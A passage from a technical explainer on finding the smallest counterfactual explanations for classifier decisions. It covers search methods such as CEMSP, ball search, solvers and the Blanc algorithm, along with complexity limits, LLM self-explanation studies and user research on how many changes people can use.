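3. If not, a step called Grow adds more abnormal features, keeping each one that leaves the prediction undesired. The search then rules out every part of the resulting set.
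4. The search repeats these steps until no sets are left.

With $d$ abnormal features, testing every set would take $2^d$ runs of the model. CEMSP needs fewer because each result usually rules out many sets.

Wang and colleagues use "minimal" to mean irreducible. They argue that the effort needed to change different features is hard to compare, so they would list a salary increase as one solution and a better degree plus a better credit score as another. Their synthetic data has a similar structure, where a case gets the desired label if feature 1 is above 0.5, or if feature 2 is above 0.4 and feature 3 is above 0. If a model had learned this rule exactly and a case had all three values too low, CEMSP would return both {1} and {2, 3}. Since the list is complete for a monotone model, its shortest entry is a minimum-size explanation.

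Both Shrink and the ruling-out steps depend on the model being monotone. Wang and colleagues argue from intuition that bringing an abnormal value into its normal range should never make the desired prediction less likely, and they assume that the trained model has learned this relationship. This assumption is reasonable for many medical tests, but training does not guarantee that it holds for neural networks such as the ones in their experiments.

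With the lender's model, CEMSP can miss the smallest explanation. If the solver first proposes income and home, the model refuses the application. Grow tries adding the employer, but this leads to acceptance, so Grow stops at two features. CEMSP then rules out every subset of {income, home}, including income alone, and returns all three changes as the only explanation. It would have found the one-change explanation if the solver had proposed income first.

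The hepatitis C data in the experiments has ten features, so each patient has at most 1,024 sets of features to test. That is few enough to test them all, which would also show whether the model is monotone for that patient.

### Comparing methods on size

One method may look better than another only because its software prunes the results. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, CEMSP left about the same share of features unchanged as Growing Spheres, which prunes its explanations after the search, and the other methods changed more. Pruning every method's output in the same way, and reporting the sizes before and after, would be a fairer test of the searches themselves.

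All the methods should also explain the same model. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) found that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in how far an input has to move before the prediction changes. Replacing only the final part of the model, which turns its internal representation into a decision, changed the results. Explanation sizes from two papers are therefore hard to compare, even if their models are equally accurate.

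The comparison must also use the same inputs, which can be difficult when a method fails on some of them. Suppose that method A explains all 100 decisions, 60 of them with two changes and 40 with ten. Method B explains only the 60 easier ones, with three changes each. The average size is 5.2 for A and 3 for B, although A's explanation is shorter for every decision that both can explain. Restricting the comparison to those 60 decisions gives averages of 2 for A and 3 for B, but it leaves out B's failures on the other 40.

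One solution is to report the share of all decisions that each method explains within a given number of changes:

| Changes allowed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% |

These figures include the failures and show the distribution of sizes, which an average hides. Reporting only A's average of 5.2 would be misleading, because none of its explanations has about five changes.

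The same problem appears in Veglianti, Antonelli and Tolomei (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks*. A hypergraph is a network in which one link can join any number of items, such as all the authors of a paper. The neural network assigns each item to a class, and the explanation removes the item from some of its links. A gradient-based search chooses the removals, with a penalty that discourages large explanations. On the PubMed data, Veglianti and colleagues tried three ways of setting this penalty:

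| Penalty | Predictions changed | Average removals |
|---|---|---|
| Highest that still works for each item | 98% | 7.44 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 5.58 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 3.74 |

The last setting seems to produce explanations half as long as the first, but it also fails on about a fifth of the items. If those items need many removals, the average would fall even if no individual explanation became shorter. SHypX on the House data set is a more extreme case. It changed none of the predictions, and its average explanation size is 0, but the method is meant to find the part of a network that is enough to preserve a prediction rather than change it.

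### Random changes as a baseline

A comparison should also include random changes, to show how much the search contributes. Veglianti and colleagues report that random removals often changed the prediction but typically produced much larger explanations than their own method. They give no figures, so the size of the difference is unclear. Because random removals often succeeded, a high success rate alone is weak evidence for a search method.

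Random removals are large for a simple reason. If each of an item's $d$ links has a 50% chance of removal, an attempt removes half of them on average. The chance that $t$ attempts include one particular set, such as a unique minimum-size explanation, is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^d}\right)^t$$

The chance that 100 random attempts include a particular set of links is about 96% with 5 links, 9% with 10, and about 1 in 10,000 with 20. A method that finds the smallest explanation for an item with 5 links has therefore achieved little. Such an item has only 32 possible sets, and Veglianti and colleagues recommend trying them all.

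Random changes become a much stronger baseline when pruning follows them. For the 50-word message, SEDC first returns 17 words instead of just "free" and "prize". A random baseline could delete all 50 words, then try putting them back one at a time in random order. If "free" and "prize" are both among the last 18 words in that order, they stay deleted and every other word goes back in. This happens in about one order in eight, and every other order gives 17 words. Twenty random orders would take about 1,000 queries and have a 93% chance of finding the two-word explanation, while SEDC needs 714 queries to find its 17 words. A search that cannot beat this baseline is hard to justify, although the message is invented and the baseline works only if deleting every word changes the decision.

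### Explanations that language models write for themselves

Language models can produce counterfactual explanations without any search. After a model classifies an input, a user can ask it to rewrite the input so that its answer would change. The model has not yet classified the rewritten input, so the user has to check both the validity and the size of the explanation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this for seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They used three prediction tasks with small tables of data:

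- whether a person earns more than $50,000, based on age and education (1,920 combinations);
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, based on its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations);
- whether a patient has heart disease, based on age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations).

They first used each model to classify every combination. This gave them a complete table of the model's decisions, in which they could look up the closest input with the opposite classification. The predictions did not need to be accurate, because the explanations concern the model's own decisions.

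The models then explained each decision under two prompts. The open prompt allowed any revised data that would have led to the other answer. The minimal prompt required the smallest change that would do so and included instructions for measuring it. An explanation counted as valid if the model gave the other answer for the revised data in a new conversation.

Mayne and colleagues measured the size of a change by Gower's distance. For $p$ features, this is

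$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range of feature } k}$$

The distance between two inputs runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they are at opposite corners of the table. The *excess distance* of an explanation is its distance from the original minus that of the closest valid alternative. Both measure how far the values move, not how many change.

The table shows averages across the seven models. Each cell gives the result for the open prompt first and the minimal prompt second.

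| Task | Valid | Excess distance of valid explanations | Exactly the closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% / 36% | 0.13 / 0.02 | 8.5% / 18.1% |
| House prices | 96% / 20% | 0.36 / 0.03 | 0.04% / 12.4% |
| Heart disease | 98% / 27% | 0.36 / 0.02 | 0.1% / 14.4% |

With the open prompt, the explanations were nearly always valid but far from minimal. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the table, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A user can learn almost nothing from that explanation about which features mattered or how much they had to change.

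With the minimal prompt, most explanations no longer changed the answer. Validity ranged from 10% to 67% across models and tasks, and no model found the closest valid input more than 32% of the time. The small excess distances cover only the valid explanations. Mayne and colleagues note that small edits tend to work when the input is already close to the decision boundary, so the two prompts' averages cover different inputs. The drop from 0.36 to 0.03 for house prices therefore probably overstates how much better the minimal prompt worked.

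They also investigated why the models failed. Of Llama's invalid explanations on the income task, 91.4% remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the classification prompt, so inconsistent decisions were not the main reason for its failures there. Difficulty with the distance formula can't explain the failures of the strongest models either, because o3 and the two DeepSeek models correctly identified which of four inputs was closest to a given one at least 98% of the time.

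A more likely reason is that the models did not predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning transcripts from the larger DeepSeek model, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to do so. The model often treated the decision boundary as belonging to some other model. A six-step prompt instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. A search such as SEDC avoids this difficulty because it runs the classifier instead of predicting its output.

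High validity under the open prompt may also depend on the task. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that models often missed the target answer, especially on mathematics problems. In one example, a model had to revise a problem so that the answer would be 25, but then answered the revised problem with 26. The results also changed considerably when the original answer and the request for an explanation remained in the conversation, which is a good reason to test the revised input in a new conversation.

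The seven models in the study by Mayne and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current models. More recent studies have measured other things. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. This suggests that the explanations contain information about the model's behaviour, but not that they are short.

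*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and pairs of sentences, always asking for minimal edits. The smallest Llama model's edits changed its own classification of only 3% of the reviews, compared with 94% for the largest Qwen model. Across all the tests, this rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. These results are much better than those for minimal prompts on tables, perhaps because reversing a review's opinion is easier than locating a numerical threshold.

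Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the edits were generally local, but they compared the edited texts only with the originals, not with the smallest edit that would have changed the classification. Their closeness score is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. The largest Qwen model scored 0.78 on film reviews, so its edits amounted to about 22% of the text. Edits can also score high without changing the classification. The smallest Llama model scored 0.83 when it first had to list the words behind its decision, but its edits changed only 3.5% of its classifications.

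They also report that listing the words first made edits smaller but less likely to work. In their figures, however, listing the words first raised the success rate in 11 of 20 settings and lowered it in 9, compared with the basic prompt. It lowered the rate on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models.

For tables, nearly all the explanations from the open prompt are valid, so backward pruning can improve them with few queries. If o3 proposes the largest possible house, a user can reset the four features one at a time, with one query each, and keep only the changes needed for the high price. Testing all the smaller combinations would take 14 queries. Both methods reduce the number of changes but leave the remaining values at their extremes. If a larger area never makes the high price less likely, the user can find the smallest area that works by repeatedly halving the range, which takes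 at most five queries for the 20 possible areas.

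## Finding the smallest explanation with a guarantee

Pruning can't find a shorter explanation that consists of different changes. To guarantee that none exists, a search can test every smaller set of permitted changes one by one, or prove that whole groups of these sets can't work.

### Testing every set in order of size

The simplest exact method, which Blanc and colleagues call ball search, tests all single changes, then all pairs, and so on until a set of changes flips the prediction. Every smaller set has already failed by then, so the explanation is minimum-size for any model, monotone or not. On the spam message, ball search needs at most 10 tests.

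With $d$ permitted changes, ruling out every explanation of up to $m$ changes takes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \binom{d}{i}$$

queries. The total grows quickly with both numbers:

| Permitted changes | Up to 2 changes | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 136 | 696 | 2,516 | 6,884 |
| 37 | 703 | 8,473 | 74,518 | 510,415 |
| 200 | 20,100 | 1,333,500 | 66,018,450 | 2,601,668,490 |

A document with 200 different words has 2,535,650,040 sets of exactly five words. At 1,000 queries per second, testing those sets alone would take about 29 days.

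These figures assume that each feature has only one alternative value. If two features have five alternatives each, testing that pair takes 25 queries. Blanc and colleagues point out that for monotone models it is enough to test each feature's most extreme value, because if that doesn't change the decision, no milder value will.

Very short explanations from SEDC already have this guarantee. SEDC tests deleting each word alone before it tests any pair, so if the first explanation it finds has two words, it is minimum-size. The two blurred segments near the chihuahua's nose are also a minimum-size explanation, since all 37 segments had already failed individually. To confirm that a three-word explanation is minimum-size, the user would still have to test the pairs that SEDC skipped.

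### A rising budget with rules about what may change

Exhaustive search can take much less computation when rules limit it to realistic changes. *PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Of the network's five features, age and sex can't change. Education can move only to a neighbouring level, occupation only to one of a few listed alternatives, and weekly hours only by 5 or 10.

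The rules form a program in Answer Set Programming, a language for stating logical constraints. The program generates every permitted combination with exactly $K$ changed features, starting from $K = 1$. The search runs the network on each combination and raises $K$ by one if none changes the prediction.

For an office clerk with some college education who works 40 hours a week, the rules allow four changes in hours, two in education and two in occupation. That gives 8 single changes, 20 pairs and 16 combinations of all three, or 44 candidates.

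The search returns the smallest explanation that the rules permit if it tests every candidate at each value of $K$. A smaller explanation may exist outside the rules. For instance, the search might return both longer hours and a new occupation for the clerk when a bachelor's degree alone would be enough, because the degree is more than one level away and the rules exclude it. If the search reaches its maximum $K$ without finding an explanation, it has only ruled out permitted explanations up to that size.

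PACE found explanations for 24% of 1,000 people, with an average size of 1.242. DiCE found them for 74.2%, with an average size of 1.953, but the two averages are not comparable because they cover different people. The rules probably account for most of PACE's failures. In a separate test, Iakovets and colleagues loosened the rules in stages, which raised the average number of candidates per person from 57 to about 925 and the share of people with an explanation from 24% to 82.7%.

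With few candidates, the exhaustive search had no practical advantage. A random search that followed the same rules and could test up to 500 candidates per person found explanations for the same 29.5% of 200 people, with the same average size of 1.305. When there were about 703 candidates per person and the random search could test only 80, it found explanations for 66.7% of people, compared with 76.7% for the exhaustive search. A random search can guarantee that its explanation is minimum-size only if it has tested every smaller candidate.

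### Using an integer-programming solver

A solver can rule out many sets without testing each one, but it needs the model's formula, not only its outputs. For the linear version of the spam filter, let $z_w$ be 1 if the explanation deletes "winner" and 0 if not, and likewise for "click", "free" and "prize". The problem is then to minimise

$$z_w + z_c + z_f + z_p$$

subject to

$$3z_w + 1.5z_c + z_f + z_p > 5$$

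This is an *integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers usually begin with an easier version that allows fractions. Here, the best fractional answer deletes "winner", "click" and slightly more than half of "free", a total just above 2.5. A whole-number answer can't be smaller than that, so every explanation has at least three words. The set {winner, click, free} is valid and has three words, so the solver can stop.

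The original filter needs one more variable, $y$, which can be 1 only if the explanation deletes both "free" and "prize". Adding $4y$ to the left side of the condition accounts for the extra 4 points. The formula now contains the interaction, so the solver returns {free, prize}, the pair that SEDC missed at first.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), by Ustun, Spangher and Liu, uses integer programming to explain the decisions of linear classifiers. Users can specify which changes are possible and assign a penalty to each. The solver finds the explanation with the lowest total penalty or proves that no permitted change would reverse the decision. If every changed feature has a penalty of 1, this explanation also changes the fewest features.

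Such a certificate can be informative. Suppose a user of the linear spam filter does not allow "winner" and "click" to be deleted together. The score can then fall by at most 5, so the message remains spam whichever allowed words are deleted. The solver can prove this, whereas a heuristic search that finds nothing may have stopped too early.

Ranking the words is enough for a linear model without extra rules, as SEDC's guarantee shows. A solver becomes useful when some changes exclude or require others. Ustun and colleagues must also replace continuous values with a grid. They note that a fine enough grid doesn't affect the result, but a coarse one can leave out the only income that would have changed the decision on its own.

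### Asking whether a smaller explanation exists

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi et al., 2019) presents MACE, which turns the search into a series of yes/no questions. MACE writes the model, the permitted changes and a limit on the distance from the original input as logical formulas. A *satisfiability solver* determines whether any input meets all the conditions.

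To find a minimum-size explanation, one would limit the number of changed features. For the spam message, the solver would find no counterfactual within one deletion but would find one within two deletions, which proves that the minimum is 2. With 200 features, repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes takes at most eight questions to the solver, though a single question may take a very long time. If the limit is on a continuous distance instead, halving gets as close to the smallest distance as the user wants, but usually doesn't reach it exactly.

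*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, reports that MACE found closer counterfactuals than existing optimisation-based methods. The "model-agnostic" in MACE's name means that it works for any type of model that can be written as suitable formulas, so it can't explain a model that a user can only query.

### Listing every irreducible explanation

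*ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) also uses a satisfiability solver, but to list all the irreducible explanations. It writes the model as conditions that must hold and the input as one optional condition per feature, such as "this vote was no". For an input the model rejects, the conditions contradict each other. A *minimal correction subset* is a set of optional conditions whose removal resolves the contradiction, although removing only part of the set does not. For features with two values, these subsets are exactly the irreducible explanations.

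Their main example is a neural network that predicts a US politician's party from 16 votes in Congress. Because a direct translation of a network into logic can be too large, they trained a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the network on similar inputs. The surrogate consisted of three decision trees and matched the network's predictions 91.66% of the time.

For one politician, the network predicted "Democrat". The surrogate had four explanations for this prediction, each changing two votes. One changed the votes on physician fees and education spending. Since the list is complete, changing only one vote would not have changed the surrogate's prediction.

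An explanation that works on the surrogate might fail on the network, or a single vote might be enough on the network. Checking both takes only 20 queries, 4 for the explanations and 16 for the single votes. If at least one of the four explanations works on the network and none of the single votes does, the smallest explanation for the network also has size 2.

The lists can be very long. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, the average number of explanations per image ranged from 4,846 to 99,174 depending on the digit, and one image had 640,868. Listing them took 2 to 78 seconds on average, but for two of the five digits the slowest runs reached the 600-second limit. If the list is incomplete, its shortest entry may not be minimum-size even for the surrogate.

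Boumazouza and colleagues suggest ranking the explanations, for example by scoring each one as 1 divided by its size. A *maximum satisfiability* solver can find a single smallest explanation without listing them all. It keeps as many of the optional conditions as possible, so it changes as few features as possible.

### Ruling out many sets with one query

If a model is monotone, a search can rule out many sets at once without knowing the formula. Suppose we keep "winner" and "free" in the spam message and delete the other two words. The message is still classified as spam, so every explanation must delete "winner" or "free". If we instead keep only "click" and "prize", the message is also classified as spam, so every explanation must also delete "click" or "prize". The two pairs have no word in common, so these two queries prove that every explanation has at least two words.

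A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, use an earlier result that every counterfactual explanation must change at least one feature in each sufficient reason. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a three-feature model that outputs 1 if the first feature is 1 or the other two are both 1. When all three are 1, the first feature is one sufficient reason, and the second and third together are another. These reasons share no features, so a counterfactual explanation must change at least two features.

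The argument works for any model, but a single query can confirm that a set is a sufficient reason only if the model is monotone. The resulting lower bound can also be below the size of the smallest explanation, because every pair of sufficient reasons may overlap even when that explanation is large.

### The algorithm of Blanc and colleagues

Blanc and colleagues use a similar idea to find every minimum-size explanation of a monotone model. The number of queries depends on the model's *sensitivity* $S$, which is the largest number of features that could each change the decision on their own for a single input.

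The spam filter's sensitivity is the largest number of words that can each change the label when added or removed alone, across all versions of the message. It is 3 here, reached when "winner", "click" and "free" are all missing, because putting any one of them back restores the spam label. In general, the sensitivity is at least the size of the largest irreducible explanation, since undoing any one of that explanation's changes restores the original decision.

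The algorithm treats the model as a *decision tree*, which tests one feature at a time until the decision is settled. The full tree could be enormous, so the algorithm computes only the parts it needs. It finds a small sufficient reason, tests each feature in it, and then looks for another sufficient reason in the model that remains. For a monotone model, two queries are enough to check whether the decision is settled, one with all the remaining features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest.

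An input follows one path through this tree. Changing a feature that isn't on the path has no effect, so an explanation of size 1 must change a feature on it. That change leads to a new path, and an explanation of size 2 must also change a feature on the new path.

A recursive procedure called FINDMINIMAL follows these paths. It receives a position in the tree and the number of changes it may still make:

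1. Run the model with the changes made so far. If the decision has changed, return them as an explanation.
2. If the tree has settled the decision, or no more changes are allowed, return nothing.
3. Otherwise, find the next feature in the tree. Continue once with this feature unchanged and once with it changed, which uses up one of the allowed changes. Return the explanations from both branches.

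The full algorithm calls this procedure with a limit of one change, then two, and so on until it finds an explanation. The loop condition in the published pseudocode is reversed, so the algorithm would stop before the first call, but the proof gives the correct rule.

For the spam message, suppose that the tree checks for "free" and then "winner". If both words are present, the message is spam regardless of the other words. With a limit of one change, the procedure therefore tests deleting only "free" or only "winner", and neither works. With a limit of two, it also tests {winner, click}, {free, winner} and {free, prize}, and the last of these works. In total, it tests five sets of deletions instead of ten. With only four words, though, building the tree takes more queries than it saves.

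For a model with $d$ features and a smallest explanation of size $\Delta$, Blanc and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most

$$S^{O(\Delta)} \cdot \log d$$

queries, compared with $d^{O(\Delta)}$ for ball search. The notation $O(\Delta)$ means "at most a constant times $\Delta$", and the theorem doesn't give the constant. The algorithm also has a small chance of failure because one of its steps is random.

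The improvement is large when a model has many features but a low sensitivity. But in the 50-word spam message from earlier, the sensitivity is 33. It reaches 33 when "free" and 16 of the weak words are already missing, because deleting "prize" or any of the other 32 weak words would then remove the spam label. Ball search needs at most 1,275 queries to find {free, prize} in that message, and the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer.

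### Why the search can't be much faster

Blanc and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least about

$$S^{\Omega(\Delta)} + \Omega(\log d)$$

queries for some monotone models, where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". For the first term, they construct a model in which one secret set of $\Delta$ changes reverses the decision. No other set of that size or smaller works, but any $\Delta + 1$ changes do. An algorithm that makes $q$ queries finds the secret set with a probability of at most

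$$\frac{q + 1}{\binom{S}{\Delta}}$$

If the smallest explanation is a secret set of five out of 200 relevant features, an algorithm needs about 1.27 billion queries for a 50% chance of finding it. But changing any six of the features also gives a valid explanation, so an algorithm can easily find one that is only one change longer than the minimum.

A different limit applies to *local* searches, such as SEDC and ball search, in which each altered input differs from an earlier one by a single feature. Suppose one unknown feature out of 1,000 determines a model's decision, so the smallest explanation has only one change. A search that can change many features at once can find that feature in about 10 queries by changing half of the features, checking whether the decision changes, and repeatedly halving the group that contains the deciding feature. A local search needs about 500 queries for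 an even chance of finding it.

### Which models allow an efficient exact search

If the user has access to the model's structure, an exact search can be much faster for some types of model. Artelt and colleagues collected results on how the time needed grows with the size of the model. *Polynomial* time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that solves every case of an *NP-complete* or *NP-hard* problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

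| Model | Finding one counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Perceptron (a linear classifier) | Polynomial |
| Single decision tree | Polynomial |
| Free binary decision diagram | Polynomial |
| Monotone classifier | Polynomial, but only for an irreducible explanation |
| Nearest neighbours, binary features | NP-complete |
| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of perceptrons | NP-complete |
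| Ensemble of decision trees | NP-hard |

The smallest explanation is easy to find for a decision tree because each leaf (an endpoint with a decision) requires certain feature values. We can check every leaf whose decision differs from the input's, count the features that would have to change to reach it, and choose the leaf that needs the fewest changes. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) proves that we can compute all the irreducible explanations of a decision tree in polynomial time.

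A decision diagram is similar to a tree, but its branches can join up again. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) finds the minimum size by working backwards from the leaves. A leaf has a value of 0 if it gives a different decision and infinity if it gives the original one. At a point $u$ that asks about feature $x_u$, the value is

$$\mathrm{mcr}_u = \min\big([x_u = 1] + \mathrm{mcr}_{u_0},\ [x_u = 0] + \mathrm{mcr}_{u_1}\big)$$

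$u_0$ and $u_1$ are the next points for answers of 0 and 1, and a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. So following the branch that matches the input adds no changes, and following the other branch adds one.

In the three-feature example from *Unifying Formal Explanations*, we can test the features in order and work backward from the last one to find the fewest changes that give the other decision. At the third feature, changing 1 to 0 gives the other decision, so one change is enough. At the second feature, one change is also enough, either to that feature or to the third. At the first feature, leaving the 1 gives the original decision, so it must change, and one more change is needed after it. The minimum is therefore 2.

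This doesn't extend to an ensemble of trees, because the input reaches one leaf in every tree and the trees share features. Ten trees with 20 leaves each have about 10 trillion combinations of leaves, although many are contradictory.

### The result for monotone models

Artelt and colleagues list monotone classifiers as solvable in polynomial time, citing Marques-Silva and colleagues, but that result concerns irreducible explanations, which are not always the smallest. The algorithm first allows every feature to take any value. It then fixes the features at their original values one at a time, and frees a feature again if every input still allowed would get the original decision. This takes two queries per feature.

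In one example, a student gets an A with full marks on a quiz and an exam. The algorithm goes through the features in the listed order and returns the exam as the explanation, since a low enough exam mark would have changed the grade. If it considered the exam first, it would return the quiz.

On the spam message, the algorithm amounts to deleting all four words and then pruning. As the previous section showed, half of the possible pruning orders produce an explanation of three words instead of two. The lower bound proved by Blanc and colleagues rules out any general method that finds the minimum explanation size for a monotone model with polynomially many queries.

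Finding the smallest explanation can be hard even when the model's formula is known. Suppose a filter labels a message spam if it contains all the words in at least one of several suspicious combinations. Removing the label requires deleting at least one word from each combination the message contains. Finding the fewest such words is the *hitting set* problem, which is NP-hard, even though the filter is monotone, its rules are fully visible, and deleting every word is a valid explanation.

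### Extra rules and approximate answers

Requiring the altered input to be plausible can make an easy problem hard. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds a second model to classify altered inputs as acceptable or not. According to Artelt and colleagues, if this second model can be any ReLU network, the problem is NP-complete even for a perceptron. Rules that leave only a few dozen candidates, as in PACE, do not cause this difficulty because the search can test them all.

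If finding the smallest explanation is too hard, a method might at least guarantee one that is close to it. Artelt and colleagues prove that a related guarantee is impossible for ReLU networks, additive tree models and nearest-neighbour models with binary inputs, unless P = NP, meaning that NP-complete problems have polynomial-time solutions after all. Their theorems concern the sum

$$\ell(h(x'), y') + \lambda\,\theta(\delta)$$

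The objective is the squared difference between the model's output and the desired output, plus a penalty for the changes multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a total within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the lowest possible, where $n$ is the size of the model and $p$ is any polynomial.

The shortest explanation a method can find is at most $d$ times as long as necessary, not exponentially longer, because every valid explanation changes between 1 and all $d$ of the features. The enormous factor comes from the first term.

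The proofs start from *3-SAT*, an NP-complete problem that asks whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Artelt and colleagues build a model that outputs 0, the desired output, if the input satisfies all the conditions and at least a huge number $M$ if it doesn't. $M$ is so large that, if any input satisfies all the conditions, every answer within the permitted factor of the best must have an output of 0. A method guaranteed to find such an answer would therefore solve 3-SAT.

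These proofs show that it is hard to find any input with the desired output, however many changes it takes. They imply that no polynomial-time method can always find a valid explanation for such models when one exists, so none can guarantee an explanation of nearly minimum size. They don't show how hard it is to shorten an existing explanation. In practice, a valid explanation is often available, for example by copying all the values of a training case that received the other decision.

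The suspicious-combinations filter is a better example for studying size alone because a valid explanation always exists. A greedy search repeatedly deletes the word found in the most remaining combinations. With $m$ combinations, its explanation is guaranteed to be at most $1 + \ln m$ times the minimum size, or about eight times for 1,000 combinations. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better factor for every such filter. Artelt and colleagues cite a similar logarithmic limit for ReLU networks, but it applies to how far the values move, not how many change.

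### Choosing a method and stating the result

Whether exact search is practical depends mainly on the number of permitted changes, the size of the explanation and the time per query. Testing all single words and pairs in a 200-word document takes 20 seconds at 1,000 queries per second, but more than five hours at one query per second.

| Situation | Method | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with no extra rules | Rank the changes by their effect | Minimum size |
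| Single decision tree | Count the changes needed for each leaf | Minimum size |
| Up to about 20 permitted changes | Test every set, in order of size | Minimum size, for any model |
| More changes, but a short explanation is known | Test every smaller set | Minimum size if they all fail |
| Formula available and small enough for a solver | Run the solver until it finishes | Minimum size for the model in the formula |
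| Solver works only on a surrogate | Test its explanation on the original model | Validity; minimum size only if every smaller set also fails there |
| None of these is practical | Heuristic search, pruning and a partial exhaustive search | A range for the minimum size |

These guarantees apply only to the permitted changes, including any grid of values. If the last row applies, you can still report more than "the smallest explanation found". Suppose a heuristic search finds an explanation of seven words in a 200-word document, and pruning can't shorten it. If tests of every individual word and every pair all fail, the minimum size is between 3 and 7. Testing all groups of three takes another 22 minutes at 1,000 queries per second and, if they all fail, narrows the range to between 4 and 7.

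Artelt and colleagues suggest that a reasonably good explanation is enough for many purposes. They argue that an application that requires the smallest explanation may not be able to use every type of classifier, so developers have to consider this requirement when they choose the model.

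## How many changes people can use

An exact search can take many hours to shorten an explanation from seven changes to four, which is worthwhile only if readers find the shorter version more useful. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 methods and found that researchers generally agree that short explanations are valuable. But the reasons researchers gave were mostly intuitive, sometimes with a passing reference to the limits of working memory.

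The few papers that recommended a particular length gave figures ranging from 1 or 2 changes to between 8 and 30. The 30 probably comes from Martens and Provost, who used it as a search limit in their work on web pages, not as an estimate of how many changes readers can handle.

User tests could have shown how many changes people can use, but only 36 of the 117 papers in the survey included any. According to Keane and colleagues, the studies that had shown a general benefit from counterfactual explanations all used ones with a single changed feature. Such studies can show that an explanation with one change is better than no explanation, but not whether it is better than an explanation with three.

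### Were the shortest explanations the favourites?

According to Keane and colleagues, a group at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests of explanation length and found that participants rated explanations with two or three changes much better than those with one. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) gives the preferred number as three or four instead, although Keane co-wrote both papers.

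Warren and colleagues' description matches *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020), in which 164 people assessed explanations from several methods. Its abstract lists concreteness, coherence and relevance as the decisive qualities and gives no preferred number of changes. In both summaries, people did not favour the shortest explanations, but the figures conflict and are a poor basis for an exact limit.

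A later experiment by the same group, *Capturing Users' Reality* (Förster, Hühn and colleagues, 2021), compared explanations of known lengths. A neural network used 13 features to place German houses in one of eight price ranges. The researchers generated two explanations for each of 51 houses. One method, adapted from Wachter and colleagues, searched for few, small changes and changed a median of 3 features. The other also favoured combinations of features that are common in real houses, and changed a median of 6.

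In one example from the second method, a house that needs renovation is priced at €200,000 to €350,000. It would have been priced at €600,000 to €800,000 if it had been well kept and had floor heating, four parking spaces instead of two, and 170 square metres of living space instead of 163.

Forty-six students compared original houses with altered ones. They rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that the two houses differed in exactly the variables that explained the price difference, and that they differed in too many. The method that changed more variables got the higher rating for explaining the difference in 63% of the pairs. Students also agreed more strongly in 63% of pairs that this method had changed too many variables. They apparently noticed the extra changes but still tended to find the longer explanations more suitable.

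This is weak evidence that people prefer length itself. Both results reached only the 10% significance level, looser than the usual 5%. Each student rated eight of the 102 explanations, and each explanation had fewer than four ratings on average. The students also found the houses from the second method more realistic, rating them 1.78 on average against 1.50, on a scale from 0 to 3. They may have liked the longer explanations for that realism, despite the extra changes.

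The wording of the question may also have raised the ratings of longer explanations. The students judged houses near their university, so they probably had some idea of what makes a house expensive there. If the network moved a house up two price ranges because of its heating alone, an explanation that changed only the heating would be accurate, but students who didn't believe heating could matter that much might still rate it low.

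### One person's easy change is another's hardest

Explanation size counts every change equally, but a loan applicant may find it easy to borrow less and very hard to get another degree. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested how well common measures agree with such preferences.

Their pilot study had 20 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each saw 20 rejected loan applications with five features: income, credit score, employment, education and the amount requested. For each application, participants chose the more acceptable of two explanations. The researchers selected pairs in which one explanation had the smaller total change, but the other had the smaller total when the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change.

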